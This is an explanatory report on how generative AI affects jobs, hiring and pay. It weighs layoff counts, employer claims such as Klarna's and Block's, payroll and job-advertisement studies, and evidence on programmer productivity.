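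A work task delegated to AI may fail. Claude judged the task successful in 67% of conversations on Claude.ai and 49% of API records. Even when a task succeeds, the employer can use the hours saved to produce more, as in the example of the ten copywriters, instead of employing fewer people.

Assisted use can also eliminate jobs. A senior programmer who works through a bug with Claude, checking every step, might once have given that bug to a junior. Anthropic would class the conversation as augmentation, which accurately describes the effect on the senior programmer but doesn't account for the effect on the junior.

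Anthropic's survey of about 9,700 Claude users, linked to their usage records, fits this concern. The people who delegated most were the most optimistic about what AI would do for their pay and job security. Only 10% of respondents thought they were likely to lose their own jobs within a year, but more than a third put the chance that a junior colleague would lose theirs above 60%. Both views could be correct if the people who delegate to AI gain and the people they would otherwise have delegated to lose. However, the sample is far from representative. About 30% of respondents worked in computer and mathematical occupations, compared with 4% of American employees, and only 12% were women. The sample also probably underrepresents people who have already lost their jobs to AI, since they have less reason to use Claude for work.

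### What executives report

*Firm Data on AI* (2026), by Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia. According to People Matters, a human-resources publication, more than 90% of firms reported that AI had no effect on employment over the previous three years, and 89% reported no effect on labour productivity.

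Another version of the abstract by Yotzov and colleagues gives a figure of over 80%, which may be the share of firms that saw neither effect. If just under 10% of firms saw an effect on employment and 11% saw one on productivity, then between about 79% and 89% saw neither, depending on how much the two groups overlap. In the same version, around 70% of firms actively use AI. If only those firms could have seen an effect, at most about one in seven of them saw an effect on employment.

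These answers suggest that most employers have not yet used AI to replace staff. But they are the judgements of senior executives, who used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week and may not know that a department head has left vacancies unfilled. The survey result is also a share of firms rather than of workers, so it could understate job losses if the firms that cut jobs were large.

The executives' forecasts show more about how they intend to use the technology. Over the next three years, they expected AI to raise productivity at their firms by 1.4%, raise output by 0.8% and cut employment by 0.7%, or seven jobs at a firm with 1,000 employees. If output stayed the same, a 1.4% rise in productivity would let a firm cut about 1.4% of its staff. The executives therefore expected, on average, to use about half of the gain to produce more and half to employ fewer people. Employees at such firms,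 by contrast, expected AI to raise employment by 0.5%.

An average planned cut of 0.7% could hide wide variation among firms. If one firm in 20 planned to cut 14% of its staff because of AI and the rest planned no change, the average would be the same.

### What the layoff counts include

*Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs economists counted 208,000 announced layoffs between May 2023 and October 2026 for which companies named AI as a reason. That is about 5,000 a month, in a country where employers lay off or dismiss more than 1.5 million people in an ordinary month. The count leaves out hiring freezes, positions that companies never advertise and teams that shrink as people leave. It can also include cuts that had little to do with AI, because nobody checks the stated reason.

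Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs, publishes a similar monthly count. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) stresses that Challenger records the reasons employers give and does not independently measure the causes. CFi.CN, a Chinese financial news site, reports the latest totals in *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026).

| Period in 2026 | Announced cuts attributed to AI | Share of all announced cuts |
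|---|---|---|
| May | 38,579 | 40% |
| October | 1,265 | 3% |
| November | 20,992 | 28% |
| January to November | 142,393 | 21% |

A tool that gradually takes over tasks would not normally cause 30 times as many layoffs in May as in October. A few large announcements probably explain most of the swings. In November, for example, consumer-products companies announced 16,807 cuts, and Ohio led all states with 15,790, according to *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026). Procter & Gamble, which is based in Ohio, had just said it would shrink its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030. CFi.CN says the company plans to do this through automation.

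If Challenger attributed Procter & Gamble's plan to AI, that plan probably accounts for most of November's total. The company would make the cuts over several years, and many could come from automating factories and warehouses, which need not involve generative AI. Andy Challenger, an executive at the firm, grouped AI with automation when he said that consumer-goods makers and insurers were now “tying AI and automation to long-term plans”, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026).

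Announced job cuts attributed to AI rose 160% in the first eleven months of 2026, compared with the same period in 2025, while all other announced cuts roughly halved. About half of the fall in other cuts came from government, where announced cuts dropped by 92%. The two trends therefore don't by themselves show that employers had started blaming AI for ordinary layoffs, though some may have.

Technology companies announced 178,450 job cuts for all reasons, more than any other industry and 16% more than a year earlier. Media companies announced 6,305, down 63%, but cuts at news organisations, which Challenger counts as part of media, rose 9% to 2,450. The media figures are a poor guide to what has happened to writers and artists because many of them are freelancers, and a magazine that stops commissioning freelance illustrations doesn't report that as a job cut.

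### How to check an announced "AI layoff"

An employer that attributes a layoff to AI is making a claim about cause, and outsiders can test parts of it.

| Question | What would support the claim | What would weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Was the tool in use before the cut? | Staff had used it on real work for months | The employer had only announced or tested it |
| Did it cover the tasks that were cut? | The employer can name the tasks and show the tool doing them | Many of the cuts fell on departments that hardly used it |
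| What else could explain the cut? | Sales and budgets were steady | Sales had fallen, the employer had hired too many people, it needed money for AI spending, or it was moving work abroad |
| Did the employer rehire? | The jobs stayed empty and output held up | It hired people again for the same work, perhaps as contractors |

The question about tasks is often the most useful. Human Resources Director observes that a plan looks a lot like plain cost cutting if the employer can't name the work it redesigns or the skills it builds. An employer that has really handed work to a tool should easily be able to say which work.

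People can also lose their jobs because of AI even when it does none of their tasks. Andy Challenger has argued that even where AI is not replacing individual jobs, it is taking “the money for those roles”. Companies worldwide are on course to spend more than $1 trillion on AI-related investment in 2026, and some may cut staff to help pay for it. A programmer who loses her job this way has not been displaced in the sense used here, because no tool took over her work.

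Falling sales are hard to separate from AI as a cause of layoffs because both can contribute to the same ones. Companies have historically saved layoffs linked to automation for downturns, according to Goldman research described in *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (Lichtenberg, 2026). An employer might buy a writing tool in a good year, keep all its copywriters, and dismiss four of them when orders fall. The fall in orders would explain the timing, but we could tell whether the tool also mattered only by seeing whether the employer hired four copywriters when orders recovered. Rehiring is therefore a better test than anything the employer says when it announces the layoffs.

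### Klarna's customer-service assistant

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, is probably the best-known case of an employer replacing people with generative AI. In February 2024 it announced that an assistant built with OpenAI had handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two thirds of the company's customer-service chats. Klarna said the assistant did the equivalent work of 700 full-time agents.

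The first two questions are easy to answer for Klarna, because its assistant was already answering customers and the company could say exactly which task it performed. But the figure of 700 in Klarna's announcement measures substitution, not layoffs of its own employees. Outside companies supplied much of its customer service, and their agents could move to other clients, so the announcement doesn't show how many people lost paid work, and displacement could have been lower than 700.

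Klarna's own workforce fell from 5,527 at the end of 2022 to 3,422 at the end of 2024. The decline has possible explanations other than AI, although people often attribute all of it to AI. In May 2022, six months before the release of ChatGPT, Klarna announced that it would lay off about 10% of its staff, and its valuation fell from $45.6 billion to $6.7 billion that summer. Later it largely stopped hiring and let the workforce shrink as people left. Its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, put normal turnover at about 20% a year. At that rate, a company that replaced nobody for two years would go from 5,527 employees to about 3,540.

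A hiring freeze could therefore explain most of the decline without any AI layoffs, although Klarna's freeze did not cover the full two years. AI may still be the reason Klarna could manage without replacing people who left. Investors were also pressing the company to make a profit, and it had grown very quickly before 2022. Its accounts don't show how much each of these causes contributed.

In May 2025 Siemiatkowski told Bloomberg that Klarna had put too much weight on cost and that quality had suffered. The company began recruiting human agents again so that customers could always reach a person. It kept the assistant, though critics treated the change as proof that the experiment had failed. Late in 2025 Klarna said that the assistant was doing the work of 853 agents. Apparently, Klarna decided that it had automated too much of the service but kept most of the automation.

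OpenAI supplied the model, but Klarna chose to freeze hiring and later to bring some people back. The same model was available to companies that did neither.

### Block's layoffs

CFi.CN lists Block, Snap and Atlassian among the technology companies that have announced large AI-related job cuts in 2026. Block owns the payment services Square and Cash App. In February its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, said it would cut more than 4,000 jobs and keep just under 6,000. He said the business was strong and that much smaller teams could do more with AI tools.

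The tools were in use. Block had released its own AI agent, Goose, in January 2025, and its programmers had been working with it for more than a year. Dorsey's claim is weaker on the second question. An agent that writes code might explain why a company needs fewer programmers, but a cut of about 40% goes well beyond programming. To support the claim fully, Block would have to show which tasks AI had taken over in its other departments.

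Earlier over-hiring is a strong alternative explanation. Block had 3,835 employees at the end of 2019 and almost 13,000 at the end of 2023. Even after the cut, its workforce would be more than one and a half times as large as before the pandemic. Dorsey acknowledged that Block had over-hired, though he said it had already dealt with the problem. Falling sales are a less likely cause, since Block's gross profit was growing.

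The most likely explanation is a mixture of AI and over-hiring. Dorsey may have decided that, with AI, Block could manage with far fewer people, and over-hiring would have made that easier to believe. Future job advertisements should help show how much AI contributed. If Block advertises for the same work again, Dorsey expected more from AI than it could do. If its business keeps growing with about 6,000 people, that will suggest it did not need the other 4,000, but it won't show whether AI had made them unnecessary or they had been unnecessary all along.

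### Why employers exaggerate or keep quiet

Block's shares jumped after the announcement. Attributing cuts to AI can spare an executive's pride, and it can also please investors, who tend to like companies that say they have become more efficient. According to Lichtenberg, more than half of the information-technology companies in the Russell 3000, a broad index of American shares, that reported third-quarter results in 2026 mentioned AI and labour together when discussing those results with investors. Employers that sell AI have a further incentive to attribute cuts to it, because their own layoffs can advertise the product.

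Executives may also cut staff because they expect an AI tool to do the work, then find out that it can't. The layoff then results from their belief about what AI can do, and the remaining staff may end up doing the work.

Other employers have reasons to say less than they know. Attributing job losses to AI can anger customers, make unions more determined and attract legislators' attention. It also frightens remaining employees, who may become reluctant to help train a tool to do their jobs. An employer that cuts jobs by leaving vacancies unfilled doesn't have to explain anything. Even employers that speak openly may be describing something other than unemployment. Jadhav and Danve report that Jamie Dimon, who runs the bank JPMorgan Chase, said in February 2026, “We have displaced people from AI, and we offer them other jobs”.

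A company's explanation for job cuts can change, as Amazon's did in 2025. In June its chief executive, Andy Jassy, told employees that he expected AI to reduce the company's corporate workforce over the next few years. When Amazon announced about 14,000 corporate job cuts that October, he told investors that they were not really driven by AI, at least not yet, and attributed them to the company's culture. Both statements could be true, since the first was a forecast, but someone could quote either one alone to blame AI for the cuts or to clear it.

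### New York's layoff form

New York has tried to get a more direct answer from employers. State law already required businesses with at least 50 full-time employees in the state to give 90 days' notice of large layoffs. In March 2025 the state's labour department added a question to the official form about whether “technological innovation or automation” was a reason for the layoffs. Employers who answer yes must name the technology.

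Bloomberg reported early in 2026 that about 160 companies, including Amazon and Goldman Sachs, had filed notices since the change and that none had ticked the box to name technology as a reason. Employers across the country, meanwhile, attributed 54,836 announced job cuts to AI in 2025, by Challenger's count.

Companies that leave the AI box on New York's layoff form empty may be telling the state the truth and exaggerating AI's role to investors. They may also be avoiding the questions from the state and bad publicity that ticking it could bring. An employer with several reasons for a layoff can also sincerely decide that AI was not the main one. The empty boxes are therefore good evidence that employers describe layoffs differently to different audiences, but weak evidence that AI caused none of the layoffs.

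The form also leaves out the most common ways an adopter can reduce paid work, which are small layoffs, unfilled vacancies and commissions that freelancers never receive. In November 2025, US senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced a bill that would cover part of this gap by requiring large employers to report how many positions they had decided not to fill because of AI, as well as how many people they had laid off. Such a rule would still depend on employers' own accounts of their reasons, and an advertising agency with ten copywriters would probably be too small to have to report anything.

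## Measure the effects on hiring and pay, with software as the main case

Payroll records can reveal job losses that employers never report, because an agency that leaves a vacancy unfilled has fewer people on its payroll whether or not it explains why. But the records don't show why the jobs were lost. If the agency had ten copywriters in 2022 and has eight now, someone still has to estimate how many it would have had without AI. Economists do this by comparing the affected workers or firms with ones that AI affected less, and assuming that both groups would have fared similarly without AI.

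### Three kinds of comparison

In many studies, researchers rank occupations by exposure to AI and check whether employment has grown more slowly in the highly exposed ones. They don't need to know which employers bought AI, so they can use data on a whole country. But highly exposed workers, such as accountants and programmers, are also more likely than cleaners and welders to have degrees and to work from home, and they fared better during the pandemic. If demand for graduates fell after 2022 for some unrelated reason, this comparison would make the fall look like an effect of AI.

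Other studies compare employers that adopted AI with employers that didn't. Suppose junior employment falls by 5% at the adopters and rises by 3% at the rest. Economists using a method called difference-in-differences would estimate that adoption lowered junior employment by 8 percentage points. This estimate is right only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without AI, which is often doubtful because people choose when to adopt. Quispe and Xu (2026), in *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers*, studied 5,346 programmers who took up the coding agent Claude Code. In the month they first used it, the number of programming languages they worked in rose by 2.5, from an average of 0.9. But a programmer may install Claude Code because she has already decided to start a project in an unfamiliar language, as Quispe and Xu acknowledge.

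Competition can also distort the comparison, because a firm that adopts AI may win clients from a rival, which then cuts jobs. If one agency adopts AI and keeps all ten of its copywriters, the rival it takes clients from might dismiss four of its ten. Comparing the two agencies would suggest that AI saved four jobs, although together they lost four.

The simplest design compares a market before and after a release. Lodefalk (2026) begins with a popular chart that shows American share prices rising more than 70% from November 2022, the month ChatGPT came out, while job openings fell more than 30%. The Federal Reserve had begun raising interest rates in March 2022, and job openings started to fall that spring, so the timing alone doesn't show that AI caused the decline.

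### The Stanford payroll study

The best-known evidence on young workers comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), the latest version of a study first released in August 2025. They used records from ADP, which runs payroll for American firms that together employ more than 26 million workers. Their main sample follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026 and covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees each month. They sorted occupations into five groups by exposure to AI, with customer-service representatives, accountants and software developers in the most exposed group and cleaners and plumbers in the least exposed.

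They found no sign of widespread job losses. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment in the sample grew by about 6% overall and by about 4% in the most exposed group. But among people aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the more exposed jobs was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the less exposed jobs (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81). Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

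Young workers' employment in the more exposed jobs fell by 11%, and the rest of the 19% shortfall comes from growth in other jobs. The shortfall therefore doesn't mean that 19% of young workers lost their jobs. Anyone who moves between the groups also counts twice, as a loss to one and a gain to the other. Suppose each group starts with 100 young workers, and five people who would have become copywriters wait tables instead. The groups now have 95 and 105, a shortfall of 9.5%, although nobody is out of work.

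Employment of all 22- to 25-year-olds fell much less, by about 2%. The two most exposed groups of jobs had employed about 57% of these workers, so an 11% fall there lowered the total by about 6 percentage points, and growth in other jobs added back about 4. People of this age make up less than a tenth of the sample, so even a large gap among them hardly affects the overall figures.

The shortfall was 15% in July 2025 and has widened since. It arose mainly because employers hired fewer young people into exposed jobs. After 2022, young workers became less likely to leave their employers, and this decline was no smaller in highly exposed jobs than in jobs with little exposure. If employers had been dismissing young staff because of AI, departures from exposed jobs should have risen relative to those from less exposed jobs.

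Suppose a company has 100 workers aged 22 to 25. It hires 25 a year, all at 22, and they all stay until they turn 26. If it permanently cuts hiring by a fifth, it will have 95 workers in this age group after one year, 90 after two and 80 after four. A single cut in hiring therefore produces a gap that widens for four years. The widening since July 2025 suggests that hiring for exposed jobs had not recovered by mid-2026, but it doesn't show that AI's effect is getting stronger.

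### Jobs where AI substitutes for people

If AI caused the gap, it should be largest where AI takes over tasks. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this with the Anthropic Economic Index, which labels conversations with Claude as automation or augmentation. They jointly estimated how changes in employment varied with the automation share of an occupation's conversations, the augmentation share, and overall use.

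Among workers aged 22 to 25, a one-standard-deviation increase in automation was associated with a fall in employment of about 10%. The association was weaker in each older age group and close to zero for people over 40. A similar increase in augmentation was associated with employment gains of about 2% among workers over 40 but had no clear association with employment among the youngest. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call this pattern their most direct evidence on mechanism. High interest rates seem unlikely to affect young people mainly in jobs where users hand whole tasks to Claude.

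The result for automation is more persuasive than the one for augmentation. The occupations with the highest augmentation shares include registered nurses and general maintenance workers. A nurse who asks Claude to explain a diagnosis is using it for augmentation, but hospitals hire nurses for reasons mostly unrelated to chatbots. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found similar results after they dropped occupations with little Claude use, which partly answers this objection. With more recent data, the association for automation held up, but the pattern for augmentation became mixed. The line between automation and augmentation is also disputable, as the different ways of counting feedback loops showed.

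One possible explanation is that AI can most easily replace knowledge that people learn from textbooks and written procedures, which is much of what a new graduate has to offer. Experienced workers also know things they learned on the job. Employment of young workers did grow more slowly in occupations that rely heavily on formal knowledge. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues measured formal knowledge partly by education, and the association was no longer significant once they accounted for the share of graduates in each occupation.

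### Interest rates, the pandemic and education

Brynjolfsson and colleagues say they have not estimated how much of the gap AI caused, but they tested several other explanations by comparing occupations that were similar in some other respect. The table gives the difference in employment growth between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations for workers aged 22 to 25, using firms that were in the data from 2018.

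| Adjustment | Estimated difference | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| None | −17.9 points | Strong |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 points | Strong |
| Remote work | −15.2 points | Strong |
| Share of workers with degrees | −9.1 points | Weak |
| All three | −8.0 points | Could be due to chance |

Interest rates explain almost none of the gap, partly because some of the jobs most sensitive to them, such as construction, have low exposure to AI. However, the measure of sensitivity is based on interest-rate changes before 2020 and mostly reflects goods-producing industries, so it may miss how the 2022 increases affected software companies. Those companies also faced a tax change in 2022 that stopped them from immediately deducting research and development costs, including the cost of writing software. But leaving out technology firms reduced the gap only slightly.

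The pandemic explains part of the fall in young workers' relative employment. Between 2018–19 and mid-2020, their employment in the most exposed occupations rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed. It has since fallen by about 30 points, erasing the pandemic gain by about November 2022 and ending about 17 points below its 2018–19 level.

If the people whom firms over-hired during the boom were still in those jobs and had simply turned 26, employment of 26- to 30-year-olds should have grown faster in the most exposed occupations. It grew about 5 points more slowly, though the difference could be due to chance.

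Education is a more serious problem, because adjusting for it halves the estimate. If AI replaces what people learn at college, the adjustment removes part of AI's own effect, and the larger estimate is better. But graduates may have struggled for another reason, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, in which case the smaller estimate is better. It is hard to tell which explanation is right, because no occupation in the least exposed fifth has more than 35% graduates, which leaves little overlap in education with more exposed occupations.

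The results also depend on the data. ADP lacks job titles for about 30% of workers, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues filled in many of them from the same people's other records. Without that step, young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth falls by 8% instead of 12%. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was 13 points in the ADP data but only 2 points in a large government survey. Both sources show similar gaps of more than 20 points in professional, information and financial services, and they differ mostly in education, health care and public administration. The finding is therefore fairly credible for office work, but applying the 19% figure to the whole economy would be unwise.

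Cerina, Nobili and Rosso (2026), in *Generative AI and Posted Labor Demand*, make the strongest case against AI as the explanation for the fall in junior hiring. They found that in occupations exposed to AI, advertisements for junior jobs fell considerably more than those for senior jobs after ChatGPT's release. But the two had begun to diverge in 2021–22, and the trend did not change when ChatGPT appeared. Suitability for remote work accounted for the difference that a simple before-and-after comparison would attribute to ChatGPT. Employers may be reluctant to hire beginners they can't train in person. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a much smaller role for remote work in their payroll data, and the disagreement remains unresolved.

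### Do the firms that adopt AI hire fewer juniors?

If AI lets an advertising agency do without junior copywriters, junior employment should fall more at agencies that use it than at those that don't. Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, looked for this pattern in the online résumés of about 65 million American workers at more than 280,000 firms. They counted a firm as an adopter if it had advertised for someone to build generative AI into its operations. By March 2025, 10,433 firms had done so, making up 3.7% of the firms and about 16% of employment.

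Junior employment followed the same path at adopters and other firms from 2015 to 2022. From early 2023 it fell at adopters relative to the others, by about 9% after six quarters, while senior employment continued on its earlier trend. Hosseini and Lichtinger found about the same difference when they compared juniors with seniors at the same firms, so a shock that affected a firm's whole staff equally can't explain the decline. As in the payroll study, the decline came from slower hiring, and juniors at adopting firms became less likely to leave.

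Hosseini and Lichtinger recognise that the timing makes it harder to attribute the fall in junior hiring to AI, because few companies could have reorganised junior work around ChatGPT within a few months of its release. They suggest that employers stopped hiring for jobs they expected AI to do soon, because it is easier not to hire someone than to dismiss them later. They can't test this directly, and they note that the fall could prove temporary if employers expected too much of AI. Another possibility is that the firms that adopted AI would have cut junior hiring in 2023 anyway. Hosseini and Lichtinger checked whether junior employment at these firms reacts unusually strongly to interest rates and found no evidence that it does.

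Danish data, by contrast, show no link between encouraging chatbot use and job losses. For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024 and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. The workers came from eleven highly exposed occupations, including software development, journalism and marketing. Early-career employment in exposed occupations had fallen in Denmark too, but no more at workplaces that encouraged staff to use chatbots than at others. Hiring, departures and total employment also changed no differently at those workplaces, even where the employer provided its own chatbot and training as well.

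The two studies measure adoption very differently. Most employers in the Danish occupations had introduced some chatbot initiative, while only a small minority of the American firms had advertised for an AI specialist. An agency that tells its copywriters to try a chatbot is making a much less drastic change than one that hires an engineer to automate its drafting. Hosseini and Lichtinger's measure probably captures the second kind of firm better, but it also selects large companies that may differ from others in ways that are hard to observe. Denmark may also differ from the United States, although hiring and dismissing people is about as easy in both countries.

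Hosseini and Lichtinger's data also end in early 2025 and the Danish records in December 2024, before coding agents were in wide use. The Danish results therefore can't rule out an effect of the tools programmers use now.

They do count against the simplest account, in which an employer buys a chatbot and then stops hiring juniors. AI could still have reduced junior hiring at workplaces that had not adopted it, if they lost business to adopters or were waiting to see what AI could do. But a general slowdown in hiring would also affect both groups equally.

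### France and Canada

The French Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026) concludes that nobody can yet determine AI's total effect on jobs, because too little time has passed and firms have adopted it only modestly, but it reports an apparent slowdown in young people's employment. In a survey of some 7,000 French firms early in 2026, Genre and Parpais of the Banque de France found that two thirds of those with at least 20 employees used generative AI. Firms expected it to have a moderately negative effect on employment over the next three years. In a euro-area survey that the Banque de France (2026) described in May, however, manufacturing and service firms that used AI more intensively tended to expect faster employment growth. This doesn't show that AI helped them grow, because growing firms may have more money to spend on AI.

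*Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (2026), a Statistics Canada study by Tahsin Mehdi and Marc Frenette, found that employment in Canada generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025, both in occupations exposed to AI and in those that were not. Growth was weaker for employees aged 15 to 29 than for those aged 30 to 49, according to Academica's *StatCan analysis examines impact of generative AI on workforce*. The Bank of Canada found that unemployed people had a harder time finding work in highly exposed occupations, while people in those occupations were no more likely than others to lose or leave a job. This matches the American pattern, but the Bank measured the change from 2019, so some of it may predate generative AI.

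Other Canadian evidence suggests a wider problem with hiring. *The Weakest Link* (Royer and Tapp, 2026) attributes more than 89% of the recent rise in youth unemployment to weak hiring and finds that teenagers were hit hardest. By mid-2026, more than a fifth of 15- to 19-year-olds in the labour force were unemployed. Few teenagers would have been hired as accountants or programmers, so AI is unlikely to explain most of this unemployment. Job advertisements for occupations exposed to AI have also moved much like those in other fields since mid-2023, according to Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed.

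A general hiring slump would hurt young people more than others even without AI, since most of them need a first job and most older workers already have one. The American data are stronger evidence of something specific to exposed work, because they compare young people in more exposed jobs with young people in less exposed ones. Still, graduates usually start work later than people in less exposed jobs, so more of them depend on current hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a similar gap in occupations that don't require a degree, which makes this explanation less likely.

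### Pay has hardly moved

Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little difference in base salaries by age or exposure to AI, although lower demand for junior workers might be expected to reduce their pay. Averages can mislead because when a firm stops hiring beginners, the young workers who remain have more experience and higher pay. So they also looked separately at new hires and at people who had stayed with the same employer. Starting salaries for young workers showed no obvious relationship with exposure. Real pay grew somewhat more slowly for people who stayed in exposed jobs, but this was true at every age. The records leave out bonuses and shares, which matter most in these well-paid occupations.

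Employers may find it easier to hire fewer people than to pay them less. Two opposing effects on pay may also be cancelling out. A tool that takes over the expert parts of a job can lower pay, as with the aircraft mechanics, while one that takes over the easy parts can make the remaining work scarcer and better paid.

In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard found that using chatbots had changed workers' average earnings and hours by no more than 2% in either direction, even among people who used them every day or reported large time savings. Most users (85%) said they spent the saved time on other tasks at work. Chatbot users were somewhat more likely to have changed occupation, and those who did had earnings growth 12 percentage points higher than other employed workers. They were too few to affect the average, and ambitious people may be more inclined both to try chatbots and to change jobs.

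These pay figures cover only people who have jobs. If a graduate would have earned $50,000 as a junior programmer but can't find work, she misses out on that whole salary, and the loss won't appear in any study of employees' pay.

### Programmers' jobs

Programmers were among the first to use generative AI heavily at work, so any effect on employment should appear early among them. The first version of the Stanford study, in August 2025, found that employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by nearly 20% from its peak in late 2022. The latest version still lists software development among the occupations with substantial declines for young workers. Salaries of young developers rose somewhat faster than those of older ones after ChatGPT's release, though the difference has since narrowed. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that firms may have cut back mainly on lower-paid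 engineers, which would raise the average salary even if no individual's pay increased.

The same pattern is milder in Canada. According to Redim's account of the Statistics Canada study, coding jobs grew between late 2022 and late 2025, mostly among people aged 30 to 49, while employment of coders under 30 stagnated. In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard found that chatbot use had no significant effect on earnings or hours in any occupation they studied, including software development.

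Technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back, so programmers are the group for whom over-hiring is the most plausible alternative explanation to AI. But the wider Stanford result doesn't depend on programmers. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues left out all computer occupations, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers barely changed, from 19.3 points to 19.0 in the sample that starts in 2021.

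### How much more do programmers produce?

Whether employers need fewer programmers depends on how much each one can now produce. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracked 802 developers at a medium-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told staff to double their output with AI within a year. The company measured output in merged pull requests, which are proposed code changes that have become part of the product. The study compared the change in each developer's output after they first used AI with the change among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same in those months.

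Average output slightly more than doubled, from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. AI doesn't necessarily account for all of that, because some of the increase occurred regardless of who used it. The main estimate by He and colleagues is that AI had raised a typical developer's output by 46%, starting with a jump of about 12% on adoption and growing with use. The exact size is uncertain, because when they used two methods that compare each adopter only with people who had not yet adopted, the average effect of adoption fell to between 14% and 18%, and neither estimate was clearly different from zero.

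The company could have produced its old number of pull requests with about a third fewer developers, given 46% more output per person, but there is no sign that it tried to. Total pull requests grew to 3.1 times their earlier level while output per developer grew to 2.1 times, so the number of people contributing code must have grown by about half. Some of the added contributors may have been managers rather than new hires, because managers increased their coding more than anyone else.

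Much of the extra work fell on the people who check code. The number of pull requests per reviewer doubled, and the share that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The share that received a comment from a human fell from about 39% to 21%. Developers did not have to undo changes more often, so quality may not have suffered. But junior programmers learn partly through code review, and they learn less from it when their work passes without comment.

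Code in a pull request still has to go through further steps before customers use it. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared each AI user with a similarly active developer from exactly one year earlier, because many apparent non-users today may be using AI privately. The table gives their estimates for people who had adopted every kind of coding tool, from autocomplete to autonomous agents. The last column uses division to convert each estimate into the number of programmers needed to match what 100 produced before.

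| Measure of output | Output with AI (1 = without) | Programmers needed for the old output |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 | 6 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 | 36 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 | 40 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 | 67 |
| Releases | 1.3 | 77 |

A manager who judges by commits might conclude that 36 programmers can replace 100. Releases are closer to what customers pay for, and by that measure the company would need 77. That figure assumes the new releases are as good as the old ones, which Demirer and colleagues could not measure directly.

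They attribute the difference to bottlenecks. However much code AI produces, people still have to review it, test it and decide when to launch. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, so one is a poor substitute for the other. In a simplified version of their model, final output is (½C⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3), where C is the amount of code and H is human effort, both starting at 1. If C rises to 2.8 and H stays the same, output rises by about 24%. Even an unlimited amount of code would raise it by only 26%. Tools that also took over reviewing and testing would remove that ceiling.

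Customer demand may also be a limit. Demirer and colleagues found more new apps since mid-2025 in several of the four marketplaces they examined, but judging by ratings and downloads, people did not spend more time on new apps in total. If programmers produce 30% more and customers want no more than before, some programmers will eventually have too little to do. However, the marketplaces don't include software that businesses commission for themselves, and demand for that could have grown.

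Employers can respond to the same figures in opposite ways. *AI boosts worker productivity*, Eastwood's summary of the research for MIT Sloan, recommends smaller teams as an obvious first step. It then lists several options, including retraining people for the later stages of development, hiring others to do that work, and keeping all the developers in more teams.

### Rewritten jobs

Employers can also keep a job and change what it involves. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* measures this with 9.4 million American job advertisements from January 2021 to June 2025. It uses a language model to list the tasks in each advertisement and judge which are "exposed", meaning that generative AI could substantially speed them up. It then separates two reasons the average advertisement might become less exposed. Employers might advertise fewer exposed jobs, or they might remove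 exposed tasks from the jobs they still advertise.

Suppose half of an agency's job advertisements are for copywriters, whose tasks are 60% exposed, and half are for event staff, whose tasks are 20% exposed. Average exposure is 40%. If copywriters fall to 40% of the advertisements, the average drops to 36%, although neither job has changed. If the agency instead keeps the same mix but asks copywriters to spend more time with clients, so that their exposure falls to 50%, the average drops to 35%.

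From the third quarter of 2023, changes in the mix of jobs accounted for 52% of the fall in exposure, and rewritten jobs for 39.5%. The rest came from the two happening together. For senior jobs, the change in mix accounted for about 71% of the fall, while employers both changed the mix of junior jobs and rewrote them. Similarly, Hosseini and Lichtinger found that at firms that adopted AI, exposed tasks became less common in advertisements for junior jobs but not for senior ones.

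Advertisements are an imperfect record of work. Employers may stop mentioning a task that everyone takes for granted, even though people still do it. Humlum and Vestergaard asked workers in Denmark directly. About 17% of chatbot users at workplaces that promoted the tools said they had taken on entirely new tasks, such as checking AI's output and fitting it into the way their team worked. At workplaces that didn't promote the tools, the figure was 8%.

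A rewritten job can still shut out beginners. If an agency removes first drafts from a junior copywriter's job and adds client meetings, it may still fill the job, but with someone who has three years' experience.

### What hiring figures can reveal about intent

If employers used two developers' tools in the same way, employment data can't show which developer wanted to replace junior programmers and which hoped to help them. The finding that young people's employment fell where users delegate tasks doesn't establish developers' intent either, because the users chose to delegate.

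Developers may have intended a large effect even if the actual effect is small, since bottlenecks may have limited what employers could save. A fall in hiring could also be much larger than any developer planned.

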